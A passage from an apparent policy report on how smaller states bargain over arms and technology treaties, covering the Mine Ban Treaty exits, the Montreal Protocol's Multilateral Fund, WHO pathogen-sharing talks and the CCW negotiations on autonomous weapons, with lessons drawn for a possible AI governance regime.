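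Laos shows why such terms appeal to some governments. American aircraft dropped huge numbers of cluster bombs there during the Vietnam War, and the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) ranks it as the country with the most unexploded submunitions. Laos took part in the treaty process from the early drafting and hosted the first meeting of member states in 2010. In September 2026 it hosted and chaired the third review conference, according to Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026).

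The members have done much of the promised work. Global Rift cites Landmine Monitor's count of 94 countries that have destroyed their stockpiles, totalling more than 55 million mines, and 32 members that have cleared every known minefield. MAG, a British demining charity, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres of mined land in 2025. It also reports record clearance of land contaminated by cluster munitions (MAG, 2026).

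However, the money does not depend on membership. The United States belongs to neither treaty but was the largest donor, providing about a third of international funding for mine action. The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* (2025) reports that after the United States cut its aid, programmes stopped in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. All six belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, and none has left. This is some evidence that aid was not keeping them in, although leaving would not have restored the money.

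The nuclear ban has delivered less. At its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, members agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The countries that carried out the tests are outside the treaty and owe nothing under it. Members also have yet to settle who would verify disarmament, though the treaty's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires them to designate an international authority to do so.

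Still, the conference adopted its declaration by consensus, about six months after the NPT's members had failed to agree. According to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the declaration calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy". Agreement was easier because no state that relies on deterrence had a vote.

### Why five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty

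Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic states were out by the end of December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia never joined the treaty and has the world's largest stockpile of anti-personnel mines, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026). The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders, where they would lay such mines only if fighting began. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and the International Committee of the Red Cross said no state had ever before renounced a global humanitarian treaty.

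The treaty's exit clause probably affected when the five left. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but a member at war must wait until the war ends. Ukraine is in that position, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected this, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names at least six that filed formal objections, including Norway and Colombia. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's difficulty helps explain why the five left while they still lawfully could.

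For the five, S in the joining condition had fallen because they now expected to face an army that used the weapon. They did not complain about money or unequal treatment. Some governments facing a similar danger chose differently. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Lebanon had cited its security situation as an obstacle since the early 2000s, but joined in May 2026 in the middle of a war, with at least 15.79 square kilometres of mined land to clear.

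Smaller states could hardly make an AI safety regime in the same way. A mine ban helps its members even if the great powers stay out, since much of the work is clearing the members' own land. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the world's AI compute. It could still influence the two governments by making some practices disreputable. The United States did not join the mine ban, but it made no new anti-personnel mines for years and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. This restraint depended on American policy, however, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the policy that limited their use.

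### Paying developing countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case of paying states to join a treaty. This 1987 agreement phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap and useful in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and rich countries had used most of them. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out.

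Those terms were enough for some developing countries. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988, and Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria joined the same year. China and India held out, arguing that the countries that had caused the damage should pay for the more expensive substitutes. They had a good deal of leverage because they had about two billion people between them in 1990. If their consumption had risen to 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world consumption in 1986.

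In June 1990, in London, the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund. The rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of using the substitute, including converting a factory. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. If a vote is needed, a decision requires two-thirds overall and a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other. The London amendment also states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that thinks it has received too little can notify the other members, who may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until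 they have met to consider its case.

This link alters the joining condition. An NPT member bears the cost of inspections and restraint whether or not the promised technology arrives. If a state could stop complying whenever the benefit failed to arrive, it would pay C only when it also received B, and it would join if

p × (B − C) + S > O

With the earlier invented values (B = 10, S = 3, C = 5, O = 4), the state would need to believe the promise had more than a 20% chance of being kept, down from 60%. The Montreal Protocol does not go this far, because the other members decide what happens after a complaint. S would also shrink if many states stopped complying. But a weaker version of the link should still make a doubtful promise more acceptable, without the donors offering more.

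The order of events is better evidence that payment worked than anything in the NPT's record. The grace period and the trade restrictions already existed when China and India refused, and the main changes in 1990 were the money and the link. But the trade penalties were also about to become stricter, and chemical companies were bringing substitutes to market, so a country that kept making CFCs could expect its exports to shrink. $80 million over three years was very little for two countries of that size, so they may have cared more about the principle that donors would cover the extra costs than about the first instalment.

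The donors largely delivered the money they had promised. The fund has approved more than $4 billion for projects, and the members agreed to add $965 million for 2024–26. Developing countries had ended almost all legal use of CFCs by 2010, and every UN member has joined. Technology was harder to obtain. India wanted a firm duty to transfer it, but rich countries promised only to take "every practicable step". Indian companies then complained that the foreign owners of HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigerators, asked for very high prices or a controlling share in the business. There was also some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of CFC-11 and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

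In several ways, the ozone problem was easier to address by treaty than arms or AI would be. Substitutes existed or were on the way, so experts could calculate what switching would cost. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and some expected to profit from the replacements. CFCs did not give one government military power over another, and the fund paid states to stop using a technology, so the payments did not spread the danger. Nobody can calculate the cost of giving up frontier AI in the same way, because a country doesn't know what it would have built. The country might also want to be compensated with access to the models that the agreement restricts. Some proposals for AI would still copy the fund.

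### Bird flu and Indonesia's refusal

China and India could threaten to do harm in the ozone talks, while Indonesia, in the dispute over flu viruses, withheld samples that other countries needed. Since the 1950s, laboratories around the world have sent influenza samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which uses them to track the virus and choose strains for vaccines. Companies received the strains free and sold the vaccines at prices that many of the countries supplying the samples could not afford.

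By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia then stopped sending virus samples after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, said it would resume only under fairer terms. Critics replied that the refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists needed the samples to detect changes in the virus.

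WHO's members took four years to reach a settlement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of May 2011. A vaccine maker that wants samples must now sign a contract and make at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Flu vaccine, drug and test makers also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half the network's running costs.

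The companies have paid most of this money, and WHO has spent much of it on laboratories and disease monitoring. Nobody knows yet whether the contracts would deliver vaccines, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. In the 2009 flu pandemic, without such contracts, rich countries had bought most of the early supply in advance, and donated doses reached poorer countries late. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. COVAX, the programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but reached one billion only in January 2022.

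### The unfinished pandemic annex

After COVID-19, WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls legally binding. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and supply the rest at affordable prices. The members could not agree on the details of this system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, so they left them to an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

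The negotiators missed their first deadline. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, gave them another year. In July the African countries and the EU put forward rival plans. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, existing databases of genetic sequences, and binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep samples and data, who may see them, and when a user begins to owe something in return.

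Genetic sequences make that last question difficult. A company can design a vaccine from a published sequence without handling the virus, as several did for COVID-19 in early 2020. If anyone can download the data anonymously, WHO cannot know whom to ask for a contract. But strict conditions on access could slow research in an emergency.

Negotiators also disagree over enforcement. They could write complete standard contracts into the annex, or set only minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. More than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Settling the terms in advance would give developing countries less reason to fear that WHO would have to bargain with companies during a pandemic.

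Another session in September ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegations saw their positions converging and agreed there was no reason to rush with so much at stake. The negotiators met again in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as their target. As of early December 2026, the annex is unfinished and no country can sign the agreement.

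Developing countries have protected their bargaining position better in the pandemic agreement negotiations than they did in 1995, when they agreed to make the NPT permanent in exchange for mostly political commitments. They have not yet accepted binding duties to share pathogens, and rich countries cannot bring the agreement into force without settling how benefits will be shared. But if a pandemic begins before the negotiations finish, poorer countries will again depend on donations, unless it is an influenza pandemic.

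Virus sharing also differs from arms control because poorer states contribute something useful, and rich countries notice quickly when they stop. In a weapons or AI agreement, most smaller states contribute only restraint, which matters little to the leading powers unless a state might otherwise develop the technology or help someone else do so. A few, such as Malaysia, would be in a stronger position, closer to Indonesia's in 2007, because an AI regime would need their continuing help to track advanced chips.

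## How have smaller states voted and negotiated on autonomous weapons?

Most smaller states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have worked on the issue inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013, and since 2022 they have also raised it in the UN General Assembly. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia and the United States kept them from starting to negotiate a treaty. Earlier, the governments behind the Mine Ban Treaty went outside the CCW when its consensus rule stopped them.

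### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The CCW, adopted in 1980, consists of a short main treaty and five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Governments agreed on the latest protocol, which covers explosives left behind after a war, in 2003. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged governments to declare national moratoriums on robots that could choose whom to kill. That year Pakistan became the first government to call for a ban. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), Brazil and France then suggested that the CCW take up the question. Brazil now wants a treaty, which other governments have been able to block in the CCW.

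Experts met informally under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which non-members, international organisations and campaigners may also attend. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Some governments wanted to follow these with a treaty, others with a political declaration, and others only with a clearer account of existing law. The CCW's review conference of December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate.

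The experts came closer to agreement on content. A growing number of states favoured a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. Since 2024 the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, has collected points of provisional agreement in a "rolling text", which delegates have revised at each session. Their instructions were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. An "instrument" can be either a binding treaty or a voluntary document.

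AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW's parties agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, writes that American and Russian delegates had deleted or diluted provisions that most others supported during the negotiations. Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, but other reporters' later accounts of the November conference describe a similar division.

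### The second route through New York

In October 2022 Austria read out a statement on behalf of 70 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and a year later Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly has advantages for smaller states because it decides by vote and includes about 67 UN members outside the CCW. Its delegates can also discuss matters that the Geneva experts have mostly left aside, such as human rights, accidental escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

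The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, collected governments' views for a report in 2024 and repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly then arranged informal consultations, held in New York in May 2025.

Supporters of a treaty have not presented New York as a replacement for Geneva, and diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that this was deliberate. A small group of mostly Western governments regards the CCW as the only proper forum, and treaty supporters wanted to keep that group involved while widening the discussion. As a result, the decision on whether to negotiate stayed with the CCW, where opponents had a veto.

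### Regional declarations and the joint paper of 2025

Latin American and Caribbean governments organised first. In February 2023 more than 30 of them met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), which has 15 members, adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. Several CARICOM members are outside the CCW, so they had no formal vote in Geneva. The Philippines hosted a meeting of Indo-Pacific governments in Manila in December 2023.

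West African states followed in April 2024, when the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) issued a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, supporting a treaty. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso had announced three months earlier that they were leaving ECOWAS. Mali and Niger had also voted against the first General Assembly resolution, so the communiqué is weak evidence of those two governments' views.

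The Non-Aligned Movement took its position earlier, in 2018, when Venezuela presented a paper to the Geneva experts on behalf of the Movement's CCW members. The paper called for a legally binding instrument. But four of the five states that opposed the first resolution in committee in 2023 (Belarus, India, Mali and Niger) belonged to the Movement, so its joint papers are a poor guide to how each member will vote.

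In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted a more concrete paper to the CCW on behalf of 42 parties that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and were ready to begin. Twelve were Latin American or Caribbean: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Five were African: Angola, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Twenty were European: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The other five were Kazakhstan, Nauru, New Zealand, Pakistan and Palestine. Two observers, Kiribati and Thailand, joined them.

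The signatories include France, Germany and Italy, which have large arms industries, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Military strength alone therefore does not decide a government's position. But governments that had backed regional declarations did not always sign in Geneva. Nigeria and Sierra Leone were the only ECOWAS members to sign, and no member of CARICOM did, although both groups include CCW parties. The others had not necessarily changed their minds. Cuba and the Philippines did not sign either, yet both sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on the subject that autumn. A small foreign ministry may have nobody following these talks from week to week. The sponsors of the 2025 resolution recognised this problem and included a paragraph on helping developing countries to take part.

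### The votes in the General Assembly

The First Committee votes on each resolution in October or November, and the full Assembly normally votes again in December. The United Nations published the committee count for 2023. The committee counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly's count for 2025 comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

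| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger (committee only), Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi (full Assembly only), Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

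Small changes in the vote totals mostly reflect absent delegations. In 2024 the number in favour rose from 161 to 166 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

The requests in the resolutions changed more than the vote totals did. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general only to gather opinions, and in 2024 it arranged the New York consultations. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". About as many states supported this as had supported the request for a report three years earlier, which suggests that the coalition held together as its demands grew. But the 2026 text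 did not specify that the instrument must be binding, so a government that preferred voluntary guidelines could also have voted for it.

India is the largest developing country to have voted against any of these resolutions, and it did so only in 2023, arguing that the work belonged in Geneva. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained in committee that year. They have no obvious shared complaint about access to technology. China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye all make and export armed drones, so they would have something to lose from restrictions. Mali and Niger, which voted against, were moving closer to Russia at the time. These circumstances are not the countries' stated reasons, but they fit the votes better than a dispute over fair access to technology does.

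The most important change was by the United States, which did not oppose the first two resolutions but voted against those of 2025 and 2026. It also supported a related resolution on military AI in 2024, then opposed it in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected to a governance regime that would place "centralized control over a critical technology".

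Voting for these resolutions commits a government to very little, and many of the states in favour are outside the CCW, so they can attend its meetings as observers but cannot take part in its decisions. Of the CCW's 128 parties, the Holy See and Palestine cannot vote in the Assembly, and four others (Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States) voted against the October 2026 text. At most 122 parties could have voted for it, so at least 41 of the 163 votes in favour came from states outside the CCW. Egypt, which signed the CCW in 1981 but has never ratified it, told the First Committee that negotiations should finish within a fixed period.

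Fewer states offer support as the commitment becomes more definite. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument, but just over 70 that are ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them CCW parties. Only seven governments formally proposed a mandate for negotiations before the review conference. The campaign has an interest in high numbers, and the counts use different criteria, so the gaps between them are approximate. The votes are an early stage of support, because no state has yet had to sign anything, give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

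Most supporters also have few autonomous weapons to give up, much as most members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons. Their support may weaken as the technology gets cheaper. Ukraine and Russia already use such weapons in battle, and a government that fears invasion might come to see them as an affordable defence, in the way that the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty came to want mines again.

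### What governments proposed for the review conference

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the review conference that November had to decide what would follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting later that year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. The United States preferred a process that had no firm deadline and would end in voluntary guidelines.

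| | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-state proposal | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol |
| Peru's proposal | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | No firm deadline | Voluntary guidelines |
| Mandate adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | "An instrument", legal status undecided |

Governments on either side of the debate could amend Peru's compromise. Norway had asked for a strong mandate with prohibitions and regulations, while the United States and Russia preferred discussions to negotiations. Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW.

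On the conference's opening day, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quoted Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, who said only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Under the consensus rule, a single state could have blocked it.

### How the conference reached its mandate

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to letting the European Union speak as an observer and would not accept the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week. He adds that many delegations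 see the EU as hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and much less about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. This is his personal view, but it concerns a real weakness in a coalition whose largest group of signatories in 2025 was European.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Peru's proposal, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Pakistan said on Tuesday that the CCW's credibility depended on the conference's decision. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had recorded 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

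According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), by Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The new rules would mainly clarify existing law.

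On Friday the drafters suggested a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework treaty. During the night, the majority agreed to one weaker wording after another:

1. a "protocol";
2. an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol;
3. an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without that presumption;
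4. at about two in the morning, an instruction to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions.

Russia still refused. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 the text no longer included the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

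The parties finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will do the work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

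The difference from the experts' previous instructions is small. They had to formulate a set of elements of an instrument, and now they have to elaborate the instrument itself. That gives them a definite object and two more years, but the parties left three matters open:

- **Legal force.** Any party can object in 2028 to turning the text into a protocol, and a voluntary document would then be the most the CCW could produce.
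- **Content.** Thöni expects the talks to settle which weapons international law forbids and which it only regulates. The mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, so a state that wants none can argue that they are not part of the task.
- **An end to the talks.** The experts have two years, but nothing happens automatically if they fail to agree. The parties could extend the work again, as they have done before.

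### Who blocked a treaty, and what the majority can do

Russia and the United States were the main obstacles, and neither complained about its share of the technology. They are among the states most able to build autonomous weapons and wanted to remain free to do so. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons and that states' defence interests must be taken into account. Giving developing countries technical help or a stronger voice in the talks would not have answered these objections. The smaller states made the concessions, giving up first the one-year deadline, then the protocol, and then the word "negotiate".

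The decisive talks, however, took place behind closed doors. Under consensus rules, a reluctant government can stay silent while another objects, so other states may have relied on Russia and the United States to object for them. India voted against the 2023 resolution and China abstained, but neither had to block anything in November because Russia did it first. If Russia and the United States dropped their objections, some states that are now silent might raise their own, including about fairness.

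The CCW itself gives the majority a way around consensus. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol to the UN secretary-general, who asks the other parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, the secretary-general must call a conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 parties ready to negotiate from the experts' text, but that margin is too thin to rely on because some of them may be unwilling to negotiate if the United States and Russia object. An opponent could also interpret Article 8 as requiring consensus at the conference, because it allows protocols to be agreed "with the full participation of all States represented".

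More members would strengthen this route. If 41 supportive states joined the CCW, it would have 169 parties and the threshold would rise to 85. The number of states ready to negotiate would rise from 66 to 107 if all the newcomers agreed. Joining is fairly easy, because a new member has to accept only two of the CCW's protocols, and it would be a better sign of commitment than another vote in New York.

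Supporters could also take the negotiations outside the CCW, as the governments behind the mine and cluster munition bans did. Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do this, depending on what the talks produce in 2027 and 2028. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until then. France, Germany and Italy would matter most to an outside process because they have military weight that most of the coalition lacks, but some Western governments still regard the CCW as the only place for these negotiations.

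## What terms do smaller states seek in an autonomous weapons treaty?

Most governments that want an autonomous weapons treaty are asking for limits on the weapons, and few have asked for a share in the technology. The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties each include a promise to share civilian technology, but the draft that experts prepared under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) does not. India and Türkiye, both wary of a binding treaty, made the clearest requests to protect civilian research when the experts finished their work in September 2026.

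### The Non-Aligned Movement's demands

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working paper* (2022), which Venezuela submitted to the expert group, mainly calls for a legally binding instrument under the CCW, with both prohibitions and regulations, and for every weapon to stay under "the direct control and supervision of humans at all times". It also calls for states to answer for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons. It rejects political declarations, codes of conduct and national weapons reviews as substitutes for a treaty.

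The paper lists seven subjects for future talks. One combines military technology, the risk of an arms race and "the technology gap amongst States", which is the paper's only mention of who has the technology. The Movement does not explain what governments should do about the gap. Sharing the technology would narrow it but spread the weapons, while a treaty restricting the leading militaries would narrow it without adding weapons. The rest of the paper favours restraint. The Movement does not ask for equipment, money or training here, although it asks for all three in its statements on nuclear energy and biology and claims a right of access to AI for peaceful purposes.

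The Movement also objects to double standards on conventional arms, because international rules control small arms but leave advanced ones largely alone. A treaty on autonomous weapons would partly correct this by restricting weapons that richer militaries are developing.

### What supporters fear

Some governments expect their own region to be where others use these weapons. In a 2024 report, the UN secretary-general summarised member states' written views, including a concern that the risks might fall disproportionately on the Global South. The summary does not name the governments that raised it. Only four African governments (Egypt, Malawi, Nigeria and Sierra Leone) had replied by late May 2024, alone or jointly, so the report is weak evidence of what Africans think. The fear is still reasonable. In Sudan's civil war, for example, both sides have used foreign-made armed drones.

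The Non-Aligned Movement's reference to an arms race reflects a second worry, about cost. A poor country cannot match a rich one's sensors, software and testing, so it is safer if the rich one accepts limits. The experts' draft would do little about this. It restricts how armies use autonomous weapons and bans those that nobody could use lawfully, but does not cap numbers or spending.

Governments also worry that the weapons will reach armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that states and armed groups could acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists might use them too. It proposes a ban on any system that targets people. It also proposes limiting other systems to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because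 a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. The July 2026 draft contained neither rule.

### The case for waiting

Singapore made the most persuasive argument against haste. Its delegate warned that a treaty could hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use autonomous weapons did not join, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting. This is a serious objection for a small country, which would join mainly to limit what stronger countries may do. The treaty would also give members no task like mine clearance, which helps them whatever the great powers do. It might still make some practices disreputable, but only slowly.

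Some committed supporters share part of this concern. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because the convention brings together states with different security interests and technological capabilities.

India's objections are broader. At the same meeting, its ambassador asked that any future framework leave room for legitimate research, development and peaceful use, and that governments avoid stigmatising new technologies. The ambassador also said that states "inhabit different security realities", opposed parallel rules in other forums, and wanted the experts to have more time for discussion. India would also like the experts to compare how governments are applying the points already agreed.

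India's exclusion from the nuclear treaty's recognised powers strengthens these objections. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have no cut-off date, but equal rules could still favour the countries that started early. An army that has already collected battlefield data and run thousands of trials can more easily show that its system is reliable than a newcomer can. The newcomer would have to develop its weapons under restrictions its rivals had avoided, and the treaty could preserve the gap between them.

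However, waiting does not close the gap with the leading countries either, because they keep developing their weapons. India also asked for no technology, funds or training at the meeting. It has its own large defence research establishment and mainly wants to remain free to build these weapons.

The experts' working definition makes India's worry about civilian technology more concrete. The definition, which does not ban anything by itself, covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that a network's sensors or data-processing software might count as parts of a weapon simply because they could feed it information. Governments might then have to put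 them through a legal review. The group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch, thought the wording meant much the same as earlier drafts, which referred to "functionally integrated" components.

Türkiye went further than India. When the experts adopted their report, its delegate said for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industry, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data (United Nations). The delegate added that the experts' work should not become the basis of a binding treaty. Türkiye exports armed drones to dozens of countries, so it is not a smaller state in this field. Its statement protects a supplier from its customers' requests, while the developing countries in the nuclear talks wanted suppliers to accept a duty to share.

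### Rivals and drone buyers

Pakistan, the first government to call for a ban, signed the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, which favours negotiations. India did not sign. Pakistan has a much smaller economy than India and would probably lose a race in autonomous weapons, so it would benefit from limits on both countries but not from limits on itself alone. Its support for a treaty therefore probably depends on whether India joins, although it could sign the paper without stating that condition.

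India and Pakistan's record on landmines supports this reading. Both have stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, which would have bound each of them whatever the other did, but they accepted the CCW's weaker rules on mines within a few months of each other in 1999. Pakistan seems to prefer a modest protocol that binds both countries to a strong treaty that only one of them joins.

The joining condition used earlier, p × B + q × S − C > O, helps to compare such countries. A treaty that offers no technology or money has no benefit term (B), so a state joins if

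q × S − C > O

where q is the chance that other members obey the rules, S the security their restraint would bring, C the cost of joining and O the value of staying out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 3 and C is 0.5. A state with no autonomous weapons and no dangerous neighbour might put O at 0.5, and it would join if it thought q was above 33%. A state with an armed rival might put O at 2, and it would need q to be above 83%. An offer of help worth 1, with an even chance of arriving, would reduce that figure to 67%. Help could therefore matter in principle, but a treaty without inspectors would give a worried government little reason for even that much confidence in its rival.

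Purchases of armed drones are a less reliable guide to a government's position. Mali and Niger had bought Turkish armed drones before they voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023. But Nigeria had bought them too, and it supports a treaty, as does Pakistan, which both makes and imports armed drones. Buyers have little reason to fear a treaty for now, because human operators still steer these aircraft and approve the strikes, so the rules would not affect them.

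In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and manufacturers have responded with software that lets a drone complete its attack after losing contact. A government that buys drones to fight insurgents or deter a neighbour may soon want the same feature, and would then have something to lose from strict rules on human control.

### The experts' draft, clause by clause

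The *Rolling text* that the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025 would forbid the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It would allow other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For example, governments should limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and make sure that they can switch a weapon off in time.

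The table compares its other terms with those that smaller states obtained in earlier treaties.

| Term | Earlier treaties | December 2025 draft |
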